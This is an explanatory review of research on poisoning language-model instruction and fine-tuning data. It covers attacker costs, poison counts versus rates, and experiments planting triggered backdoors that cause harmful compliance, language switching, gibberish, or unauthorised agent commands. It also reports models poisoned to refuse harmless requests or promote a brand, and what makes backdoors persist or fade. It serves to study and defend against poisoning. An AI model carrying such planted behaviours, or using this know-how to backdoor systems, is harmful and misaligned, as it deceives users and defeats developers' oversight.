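# What it costs to poison instruction and fine-tuning data with machine-written samples

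## What an attacker has to pay for

Instruction tuning is the stage of training in which a language model learns to follow requests. A developer first pretrains the model on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) of general text, which teaches it to continue a passage plausibly. At that stage, the model may respond to a question with more questions. The developer then trains it on pairs of instructions and good responses, and it begins to behave like an assistant. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) defines an instruction as a question-and-answer pair, or a chain of them in a multi-turn conversation. A fine-tuning corpus is any dataset used for training after pretraining, including instruction pairs.

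Data poisoning means planting examples in a training set so that the model learns something its developer does not want. Instruction tuning is an attractive target because a small amount of data can have a large effect. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced an automated poisoning pipeline called AutoPoison, noted that developers were getting good results from around 10,000 conversations. Language models can now write thousands of plausible examples for very little money. How much that helps an attacker depends on what the attacker previously had to pay for.

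### Where the data come from

A developer's staff, hired contractors, and volunteers on crowd-sourcing projects write some instruction data by hand, and some of those projects accept anonymous sign-ups. People also produce instruction data without quite meaning to when they talk to chatbots. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) counts these conversations as a separate source, since several public services log them and researchers release the logs.

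Much of the rest is older text adapted into instructions. Developers use templates to turn evaluation benchmarks into instructions, and *DS²-Instruct* (2026) describes a line of work in which a language model converts ordinary web documents into instruction pairs. The web sources are far larger than the handwritten ones. For *FineInstructions* (2026), researchers gathered user-written queries to turn into templates, including 10.6 million from a StackExchange collection and 7.47 million from Reddit, against 14,700 from Dolly and 3,920 from OpenAssistant, two well-known handwritten collections.

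Developers also fine-tune models on other models' output. In an early example, Stanford trained Alpaca on instructions distilled from GPT-3.5. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the practice is growing and makes it harder to tell where data came from.

Two recent models mix these streams but handle the responses differently. An Amazon team fine-tuned Rufus-Air on 9.01 million examples, all from 17 public datasets. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces those datasets back to GitHub pull requests, Wikipedia, conversations that users had shared on a public site, and the output of a dozen or so other models. The team used the records as released and rewrote no responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented model family that also drew on volunteers and chat logs. The 2.27 million examples for its 7-billion-parameter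 reasoning model include 83,054 prompts from the chat collection WildChat and 6,800 from OpenAssistant, but the developers kept only the prompts from those two sources and had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write new responses. That step would have removed a bad answer planted in OpenAssistant, whereas one in Amazon's 17 datasets would have gone into training unless a later check happened to remove it.

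### What a poisoned sample teaches

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning broadly, as an attack during the training stage of a machine-learning system. The main division is between backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a particular feature called the trigger, and behaviours that need no trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) count a backdoor as successful only if the model misbehaves reliably when the trigger is present and keeps its usual behaviour and abilities when it is absent. The second condition makes a backdoor hard to find, because the model passes ordinary evaluations, which do not contain the trigger.

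A planted behaviour without a trigger shows up in ordinary use. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* describes one model that works a brand name into its answers and another that refuses harmless requests with plausible excuses. This suits an attacker who wants to reach the general public, because nobody has to type a secret phrase. But a developer who reads a few hundred ordinary answers may notice the behaviour.

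The distinction is not sharp. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, includes a model that turns negative whenever the conversation concerns one particular public figure. The trigger is the topic rather than an inserted word. *ToxScreen* classes this as a backdoor and rates it the stealthiest attack in its benchmark, because a search for odd tokens finds nothing unless the defender already suspects that topic.

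Poisoned samples also differ in how they look to a reader. The response in a crude sample may be plainly wrong or only noise, while a clean-label sample has a fluent, relevant response. The term "clean-label" comes from image and text classifiers, where it meant that a human checker would agree with the label on the planted example. Open-ended questions have no correct label, so *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* instead requires that the response make sense, follow the instruction and contain no grammatical errors. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more samples than crude ones, and defences that clean the training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it. Both findings come largely from work on classifiers and may not hold unchanged for models that write prose.

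### Four costs

An attacker has to write the samples and place them in a dataset that someone else will train on. The attacker also loses some samples to filters and doesn't know whether the attack worked.

A language model directly lowers the cost of writing poisoned samples. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), a survey of instruction tuning, rates manual construction high on quality but low on scale, because it takes experts or crowd workers with detailed guidelines. An attacker who writes convincing samples by hand is slowed by the same bottleneck, which a model removes. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, calls the cost of preparing samples "negligible" relative to model training. That is a weaker claim than it sounds, since the victim pays for the training, but a few hundred short answers are unlikely to cost much by any standard.

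Crude poison was already cheap to produce. In the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, the planted documents ended in random tokens, which a short script can generate without a language model. Cheap machine-written text therefore matters most for clean-label poison, because people used to have to write each response.

An attacker also has to get the samples into a training set. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the Souly study, argued when it published the results that attackers had always been limited mainly by access to data that would end up in a training set, rather than by the number of samples they needed. The obstacle varies with the source. A contractor has to get hired, a volunteer has to get past whatever moderation a project has, and a web page has to be one that somebody later collects. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post by Microsoft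 security researchers, treats poisoned datasets and model checkpoints as a supply-chain threat, as security teams have long treated tampered software packages. Developers who build on each other's releases inherit each other's data. Still, a model that writes good answers does not by itself get anyone hired or any dataset adopted.

After placement, filtering removes some samples. The *Olmo 3* team removed examples with incomplete reasoning, code that failed its tests, heavy repetition or mentions of other model developers, and cut back on topics that did not suit the model. The Amazon team checked formatting and length, then removed 4,187 of about nine million examples because they overlapped with the benchmarks it planned to report. Most of these checks target poor or irrelevant data rather than malicious data, but they can still remove a poisoned sample. Using a language model to write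 the samples may indirectly help the attacker, if fluent text passes the filters more often than clumsy text.

Finally, an outside attacker has to choose samples without knowing how large the final dataset will be, what else it will contain, which samples will survive or what further training will follow. The attacker in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* seems a fair picture of such an outsider, with no access to the victim's model and no control over its training. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the samples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. The attacker can plant more samples than seem necessary or accept a fair chance that the attack will fail.

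A rough formula puts the four together. Let *N* be the number of samples that must reach training, *s* the share of placed samples that survive filtering, *w* and *p* the cost of writing and placing one sample, and *q* the chance that the attempt works once those *N* samples are in. The expected cost of one success is then

(*N* / *s*) × (*w* + *p*) / *q*.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker needs 100 samples in training, half of the submitted samples survive, each sample costs $1 to write and $4 to place, and half of all attempts work. The attacker must write and place 200 samples, which costs $1,000 per attempt, or $2,000 per success. If a language model cuts the writing cost to nothing, the cost per success falls by a fifth, to $1,600. If placement were already free, the same model would remove nearly the whole cost. The saving therefore depends on writing's share of the total cost,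 which differs between data sources. The formula oversimplifies by treating placement as a cost per sample. One accepted dataset can carry thousands of samples, which makes placement closer to a fixed fee.

### Count and rate

The formula does not determine *N*. The poison count is the number of poisoned samples in the training set, and the poison rate is their share of that set. The two are interchangeable in a single experiment, where the dataset size is fixed, but as a dataset grows, keeping the same poison rate requires more poisoned samples.

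Suppose a behaviour takes hold once 1% of the training data is poisoned. An attacker then needs 10 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 examples and 10,000 in a set of a million. As the developer adds clean examples, the set becomes harder to poison with no extra effort, because the attacker has to pay for more samples. Now suppose 10 samples are enough whatever the size of the set. In the set of a million, they make up 0.001% of the data. The attacker pays the same as for the set of 1,000, but the developer has a thousand times as many examples to search.

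Fine-tuning corpora have grown enough for this to matter. The table compares a round figure of 10,000 conversations from 2023 with four later collections. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) gives the sizes of two open collections, Tülu 3 and Llama-Nemotron. The fixed count of 100 is only for the arithmetic and is not a measured threshold.

| Collection | Examples | Samples needed at a rate of 1% | Share that 100 samples make up |
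|---|---|---|---|
| Typical instruction set, 2023 | about 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Tülu 3 | 939,000 | 9,390 | 0.011% |
| *Olmo 3* (7B, reasoning) | 2,268,468 | 22,685 | 0.0044% |
| Rufus-Air | 9,014,929 | 90,149 | 0.0011% |
| Llama-Nemotron | over 40 million | over 400,000 | under 0.00025% |

Researchers studying poisoning during pretraining usually assumed that the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data, 0.1% in one well-known case, which implied that the danger shrinks as models and their datasets grow. But Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned samples was enough across the sizes they tried. If that holds for fine-tuning corpora in general, the fourth column of the table is the most worrying.

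The amount of poison an attacker needs can also fall between a fixed count and a fixed rate. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) analyses a method of adjusting a finished model using user preferences gathered in rounds, and proves a limit on how much poisoning can affect it. Other things equal, the number of preferences an attacker must control per round to have a significant effect grows with the square root of the dataset's size. A hundred times more data therefore requires ten times more poison, so the count rises but the rate falls. The guarantee covers only that method, not ordinary instruction tuning, but it shows that the training procedure helps determine which rule applies.

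Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer only in German wrote lists of numbers in response to prompts that all mentioned one user name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction for prompts that named other users or no user, the copy answered in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned the name and to none of the others. The poison rate had fallen from 100% to under 5%. Extra training steps did not explain the change, because training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German.

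Their tentative explanation is that clean lists without the name provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists the name and the task always occur together, so those lists alone don't teach the model to connect German with the name in particular. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, and it still took a minimum number of poisoned examples. Real fine-tuning corpora mix many tasks, so it is hard to say how often these conditions arise outside a laboratory. But the result undercuts an assumption that the count view and the rate view tend to share, that clean data either dilutes poison or has no effect on it. It also means that a developer who tests a suspicious batch by itself can wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

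### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on these costs, and none covers all of them. Only training experiments show cause and effect. Researchers train models with and without poison, vary one thing at a time and measure the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. These experiments can estimate *N* but not the cost of placement, because the experimenter puts the samples in directly. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of examples at will, and they acknowledge that how feasible this is for fine-tuning data, for instance through infiltrated contractors, is less well studied than for the public web.

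Cost models attach prices to the steps and add them up, much as the formula above does. They help identify which price matters most, but they are only as reliable as the prices used. Measurements of real datasets, such as the *Rufus-Air* list of sources, show where an outsider's text could enter and how much of a corpus comes by each route. However, a list of sources cannot show whether anyone has used one of them to plant anything.

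The best evidence of whether people do this comes from reported cases, and there are few. NIST names three, involving Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new input after release, so attackers could keep sending samples, which they can't do with a fine-tuning corpus collected once. More recently, in January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed faulty code to the crawlers that gather AI training data, but it was unclear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies would filter the material out (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*).

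## Experiments that vary the size of the training set

To learn whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training set, researchers have to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. Most earlier studies of poisoned fine-tuning data added bad examples to a single dataset and reported their share. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published experiments that vary both the amount of clean data and the number of poisoned examples, in fine-tuning as well as in pretraining.

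### Fine-tuning

The main fine-tuning runs used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The team planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them. Each training set contained ordinary instructions and answers, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger followed by compliant answers written by another model. Each run made one pass through its training set, with the poisoned samples shuffled among the rest, and the team ran each setting five times. The attack success rate here is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model complies with.

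The size of the training set made very little difference. The success of the poisoning depended on the number of poisoned samples, and the curve for 100,000 examples lay close to the curve for 1,000.

The backdoor also stayed hidden. One model, trained on 100 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused every harmful request without the trigger, and 93% of those that had a similar-looking phrase instead. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but the poison doesn't seem to have caused this, since a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples fell further, to 50%. The training answers were free text and the test required a letter, which explains part of the drop.

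The team repeated the harmful-request test on GPT-3.5-turbo through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to the public. The number of poisoned samples again mattered far more than the size of the training set, although GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned samples than Llama did. The reason for this difference is unclear because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models.

The most usable numbers come from a second GPT-3.5-turbo test, in which the backdoor made the model answer English questions in German. The team built training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in all three the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is limited for the largest set because cost restricted the team to one run for most poisoned-sample counts.

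In the harmful-request experiment, the team matched every poisoned sample with exactly one clean refusal, so a larger training set had more ordinary instructions but no more refusals. A real safety-training set might contain thousands of refusals, which are the clean examples most relevant to the planted behaviour. The language-switching test partly addresses this limitation. Its clean examples were all English questions with English answers, much like the poisoned ones apart from the trigger and the German, and using a hundred times more of them made little difference.

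### Pretraining

Pretraining data is a different target from fine-tuning data, but pretraining datasets are so much larger that experiments on them can test the number of poisoned samples needed over a far wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a computing budget well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times.

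The attack was meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 for every model at the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

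Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

The comparison across model sizes is confounded because larger models got more data and also tend to learn from fewer examples. The extra clean text might have diluted the poison while the extra parameters made up for it. The versions with half and double the data help separate these effects because they vary the clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. Separate experiments on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers released its intermediate checkpoints, also help. The team resumed Pythia's pretraining and poisoned the data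 to make the model switch from English to German, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Runs at different rates reached similar success after training on the same number of poisoned samples.

In another Pythia test, the team took checkpoints from early, halfway and very late in the original training run and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. A batch is the group of examples, here 1,024, that a model processes before each parameter update. Four poisoned batches were enough at every checkpoint, though the latest had already been trained on four times as much clean data as the earliest.

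The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when the team packed more of them into each batch. The team suspects that a model has to take a certain number of update steps on poisoned data, so putting several poisoned samples in one step partly wastes them. This should matter little for an outsider's samples, which would normally be spread thinly across batches.

### The fitted trend

Souly and colleagues then looked for formulas that describe their results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of basic operations for the simplest expression that fits the data. With β for the poison count and *n* for the size of the training set, the formula for Llama was

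ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β).

The inner term, 0.86^β, shrinks by 14% with each added sample. When β is zero the formula reduces to 0.86/*n*, which is close to nothing. As β grows, the exponent approaches zero and the success rate approaches 0.86. Solving for the count gives

β = [ln ln *n* − ln ln(0.86/ASR)] / ln(1/0.86).

The formula depends on dataset size *n* only through ln ln *n*, which rises from 1.93 at *n* = 1,000 to 2.44 at *n* = 100,000. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned samples at the smaller size and about 34 at the larger. The attacker therefore needs only three or four more samples for a hundredfold increase in data. If the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, the number would rise from 30 to 3,000.

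The exact figures from the fitted formulas don't deserve much trust. The Llama formula can never exceed 86%, yet the team measured 96% in one of its models. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the printed formula is ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^β). Solved for 80%, it gives 32 samples at *n* = 1,000 and 37 at *n* = 100,000, well below the 50 to 90 that the team reports from its runs. The Pythia formula leaves out *n*, and solving it for 80% gives a β of about 3, which makes sense only if β there counts whole poisoned batches. The team warns that many functions look alike over the tested range, and that a different choice of permitted operations could produce a different equation. The fits do support the general shape, a steep rise in attack success with the number of poisoned samples and almost no dependence on the size of the training set.

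### What moves the count

Some training settings, most clearly the learning rate, matter much more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. In the language-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues kept the training set at 1,000 examples and raised the learning-rate setting from 1 to 16. The number of poisoned samples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20. Llama showed the same tendency. The developer chooses the learning rate, so an outsider has to guess a setting that can change the required number of samples more than fourfold.

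The order of the data also matters. The attack worked best when the team shuffled the poison in with the clean examples, which then did almost nothing to weaken the backdoor. When the team put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed gradually erased the backdoor, and its success rate was close to zero after 100,000 of them.

When the poison came at the end of training, a hundred or more samples worked well but 20 did not, even though 20 at the beginning had some effect. The authors have no good explanation, but suggest that the clean fine-tuning beforehand somehow leaves the model in a state where the behaviour is harder to learn. With a learning rate that falls steadily over the run, as developers often use, poison at the end hardly worked at all, because the last updates are so small. Shuffled poison worked about as well under that schedule as before.

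A poisoned dataset is therefore more likely to leave a working backdoor if the developer shuffles it into the final training mix than if they use it in an early stage, before a long run of clean training.

### What weakens the backdoor

More pretraining on clean text also weakened the Pythia backdoors, though slowly. Three backdoors that had all reached almost perfect success faded at different speeds, depending on how the team had mixed in the poison. With only three cases, the authors decline to say what makes a backdoor last. In one test, the model at first also reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly, so for a time the backdoor was weaker but more precise.

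Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Answering in German stood in for misbehaviour in these tests, so the team simulated safety training with examples in which a user asks in German and the assistant replies in English. The team started from two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned samples among 10,000. About 100 corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples cut it almost to zero, whether or not the team had first trained the model on the 52,000 instructions of the Alpaca dataset.

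This is encouraging for developers, but the corrective examples addressed the very behaviour that the attacker had planted. Safety training covers obvious targets such as harmful requests, but developers won't have corrective examples for a behaviour they have never thought of, such as a bias towards one brand. The authors also point out that OpenAI's service probably adjusts only a small part of the model, which may make a backdoor planted that way easier to remove.

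The largest gap in the study is whether backdoors survive full post-training (everything a developer does to a model after pretraining). Souly and colleagues state that they demonstrate no successful end-to-end attack. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that attacks using 250 documents had no success after post-training in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, though these results come from single runs. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues also assume that the attacker can get samples into the data.

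The behaviours were also simple, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that gibberish from a 13-billion-parameter model doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a far larger one to steal data.

### Later tests of the count

Other researchers have since varied the size of a fine-tuning set. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, also planted compliance with harmful requests, but they used samples whose responses contained nothing harmful. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, backdoored an agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to software) to slip an unauthorised command in among the legitimate ones. A precedent from 2021, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, concerns models that match images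 with captions.

| Experiment | Range of data | Poison count |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo, answers in German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining, gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 250 worked, 100 did not |
| Tan and colleagues, compliance with harmful requests | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | about 50 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, unauthorised command | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | none worked below 750, common from about 1,000 |
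| *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, images | 50,000 to 3 million examples | 300 worked throughout, 75 only up to 1 million |

"Near-constant" means that for a given behaviour, model and training recipe, the number of poisoned samples an attack needs changes little as clean data grows. That number still differs between attacks by more than a factor of ten. The 100 samples in the earlier cost example would be more than enough for the German backdoor but too few for the unauthorised command.

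*SilentCall* most cleanly separates the effect of the number of poisoned samples from that of their share of the training set. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently over 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, and counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples reached that threshold, even when those samples made up nearly half of the training set. The runs showed no steady trend when sorted by poison rate.

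Near the threshold, the attack's success depended on chance. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with almost the same training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who can't rerun the victim's training would have to aim well above the threshold to be fairly sure of success, and a developer couldn't tell from the loss whether the attack had worked.

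Clean data had one clear effect in these runs, which was to make the backdoor less likely to fire on ordinary requests. Where there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. For an outsider whose samples are a tiny part of a developer's corpus, the developer's own data would help hide the backdoor at no cost to the outsider.

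However, these replications cover narrow ranges. Tan and colleagues varied the total size tenfold, and Pallakonda and colleagues varied the clean data only fourfold, so neither group could have detected a slow rise in the number of poisoned samples required. Tan and colleagues also paired each poisoned sample with a clean refusal, as the 2025 Llama experiment did, so their results have the same limitation.

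The image study covers the widest range of training-set sizes in the table, and the constant count breaks down there. With 300 poisoned examples, success stayed the same from 50,000 training examples to 3 million. With 75, it held up to a million and then weakened at two and three million. A count well above the minimum may therefore look constant over a range in which a smaller count has begun to fail. Image-caption models learn differently from chat models, so the figures don't carry over. But current instruction collections are much larger than any set these fine-tuning experiments tested. The largest set in the 2025 experiments had 100,000 examples, less than a twentieth of the data behind the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. Applying the near-constant count to corpora of several million examples is reasonable, but still an extrapolation.

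### Attempts at a theory

Theorists have tried to explain why so little poison is enough. Older mathematical guarantees mostly depended on the poison rate and became useless when the rate was tiny. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single poisoned sample can be enough to backdoor some simple models, even if the attacker has never seen the individual clean examples.

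The proof requires that one sample to become more extreme as the dataset grows. For a linear classifier, which adds up its inputs with different weights, the poisoned input must have a length of at least roughly *n* × τ × *R*, where *n* is the number of clean examples, *R* is the greatest length that any of them can have, and τ is a small number that limits how closely they line up with the direction the attacker chose. The required length therefore grows in proportion to the number of clean examples. The paper does not address whether anybody would notice such a sample, though much shorter inputs worked in its experiments on real data. Text offers less room to replace many poisoned samples with one extreme one, because a document can only contain tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

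*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) addresses the 2025 findings by analysing a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those examples by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the label of the other class. The shift is the trigger, and α measures its strength.

If the neuron can only weigh its inputs, success depends on πα², where π is the amount of poison and α is the strength of the trigger. An attacker using a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong to have the same success. If the neuron can also learn new features from the data, as modern networks do, it learns to detect the trigger, and success depends on πα⁴. The trigger then needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong for the same reduction in poison. Simple models fitted to synthetic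 data and to three image collections closely matched both rules.

This analysis only partly explains the near-constant count, though the authors present it as a mechanism. It does show that learning features makes a model less sensitive to the poison rate than older theory implied. But if the count stays fixed while the dataset grows a hundredfold, the rate π drops to a hundredth of its value, and under their better rule the trigger still has to become 3.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger as they added data, and it isn't obvious what strength would mean for a phrase in a prompt.

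The poison rate matters more for general loss of quality than for backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality followed a power law, *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poison rate and *C* and *a* depend on the model and on how long it has trained. They used much higher rates than backdoor studies do, and did not test for backdoors. Their result still suggests why a few hundred samples in a huge corpus might teach a model a trigger while barely affecting its general quality.

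### When clean data changes the outcome

Clean data strengthened a backdoor in the German-numbers experiment by Clarke and colleagues, but the backdoor still depended on the number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists in the mix, the student model began to learn the behaviour only from about 500 poisoned ones.

The same team found a similar pattern when it fine-tuned models to name birds. The poisoned examples all used the same user name, and their answers were species names that had gone out of use since the 1830s. The planted trait was a 19th-century persona on unrelated questions. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of answers to that user showed the persona. After the team added 20,000 clean examples with modern names, the share was 77.3% in Gemma-3-4b, a small open-weight model from Google. A control run of the same total size, but with only 100 poisoned examples, reached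 7.7%.

The authors turn their explanation, that clean examples provide a contrast, into a small regression model. Let *n*ₚ be the poison count, *n*꜀ the number of clean examples, and *q* a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The fraction *L* of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present is then

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

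The constants *a* and *c* represent the pull of training towards the original model. The authors set them at 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the last term is 30 and *L* is about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, the last term nearly vanishes and *L* rises to 76%. More clean data would barely raise *L* further, because the remaining term, *c*/*n*ₚ, depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned examples, *L* could not exceed 25%.

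On this account, the number of poisoned examples needed should stay fixed wherever contrasting clean data is plentiful, because the clean examples never contain the trigger and so don't contradict what the model learns about it from the poison. The matched refusals in the harmful-request experiments would have supplied this contrast from the start, which may be why nobody saw poisoning fail there for lack of clean data. The authors call their explanatory model a simplified hypothesis, and its equation rules out a known result, in which Gemma learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

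Clean data can also weaken the effect of poison. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on preference data, where people choose the better of two answers. In that work, poison rates below about 5% failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all requests. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) likewise reports that mixing in clean data can weaken its attack if the defender has enough trusted data.

Even the German-numbers backdoor weakened again at very low poison rates, once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. That limit evidently doesn't apply to every behaviour, because in the Llama experiment the model still learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned samples among 100,000 examples, when only about one batch in thirty would have contained poison.

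## Experiments that vary the model and the behaviour taught

The number of poisoned samples that works for one model and behaviour may not work for others. To test this, other researchers have kept the training set roughly the same size and varied the model or the planted behaviour.

### Early work on model size

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples from ten text-classification datasets, five of which they had poisoned. The models learned to label texts that mentioned a particular name as positive. With 100 poison samples in its training data, all negative texts falsely labelled as positive, the 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled 92.8% of the negative test texts that mentioned the name. Those texts came from 13 tasks the model had never trained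 on. The 770-million-parameter model mislabelled fewer than half as many, and the team warned that poisoning would become a bigger problem as models grew.

Correctly labelled samples worked less well. The success rate was 55.6% with 100 of them and 77.6% with 400, which is consistent with NIST's general remark that clean-label backdoors need more samples.

In another experiment, the name made the model produce useless output on any task, such as a single letter instead of a summary. The size trend reversed here. When the name appeared, the smallest model's score fell by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0.

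The same experiment showed that the effect of poisoned samples also depends on how widely they are spread across training tasks. Wan and colleagues divided 756 poisoned samples among different numbers of tasks. Scores fell by at least 42.9 points when the samples were spread over 36 tasks, but by only 10.6 points when they were concentrated in two, hardly more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost. An outsider who can reach only one or two of a developer's sources may therefore get much less effect from the same number of samples.

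Three model sizes from one family were too few to show whether larger models are easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One dataset taught the models to comply with harmful requests, and another taught hostility towards one politician. A third planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code under a certain condition. The team graded each model's answers before and after fine-tuning and calculated the difference.

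Larger models learned moderately more of the harmful compliance and the political bias. On the 0 to 1 scale for harmful compliance, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more, if the team used natural logarithms in its regression. Larger models also tended to learn more of the code backdoor, but that trend could have been chance (p = 0.13).

Contrary to the overall trend, larger versions of Google's Gemma-2 learned less from the poison. Excluding the Gemma-2 family made all three trends statistically significant after five passes, but this is weak support for the code result because the reason for excluding it came from the results themselves. The smallest Gemma-2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, which may explain the family's reversed trend better than any special resistance in the larger versions.

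### Ten samples in twelve models

*PoisonForge* used far fewer poisoned samples, 10 alongside 1,000 ordinary examples. It fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, to include a certain kind of word (a year, an animal, a place or a person's name) in their answers to one type of creative-writing task. The task itself set off the behaviour, without a trigger phrase, and the word appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks on average.

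On their main task, the team tried 16 variants of the attack. The variants differed in the kind of word, whether the model had to learn one exact word or any word of that kind, and whether each poisoned sample mentioned it once or five times. The most effective variant against each model had a success rate above 70% for 11 of the 12 models, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The mean over all models and variants was only 38.8%.

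The worst-case figures are evidence that 10 samples can be enough for an attack to work, and that a model which resisted one or two variants may still be vulnerable to another. They don't measure how likely an attack is to work, because the team tested all 16 variants and then picked each model's worst, whereas an outsider who can't see the victim's training has to choose one in advance. Taking the highest of 16 noisy measurements also tends to overstate the true maximum.

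The mean better predicts the result for an attacker who picks a variant blindly, but real attackers presumably wouldn't do that. Some choices worked better everywhere. Where the model had to learn one exact word, for example, five mentions per sample gave 57.7% on average and one mention gave 26.0%. An attacker who knew this could expect to beat the mean. But the 38.8% comes from the most vulnerable of the three main writing tasks, and the means for the other two were 22.0% and 12.3%.

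A success rate of 38.8% means that the word appears in that share of the answers. Neither figure is *q* in the earlier cost formula, which is the chance that an attempt works. A rate of 38.8% might satisfy an attacker who wants to promote a place name, but it would not satisfy one who needs a particular action on a particular day.

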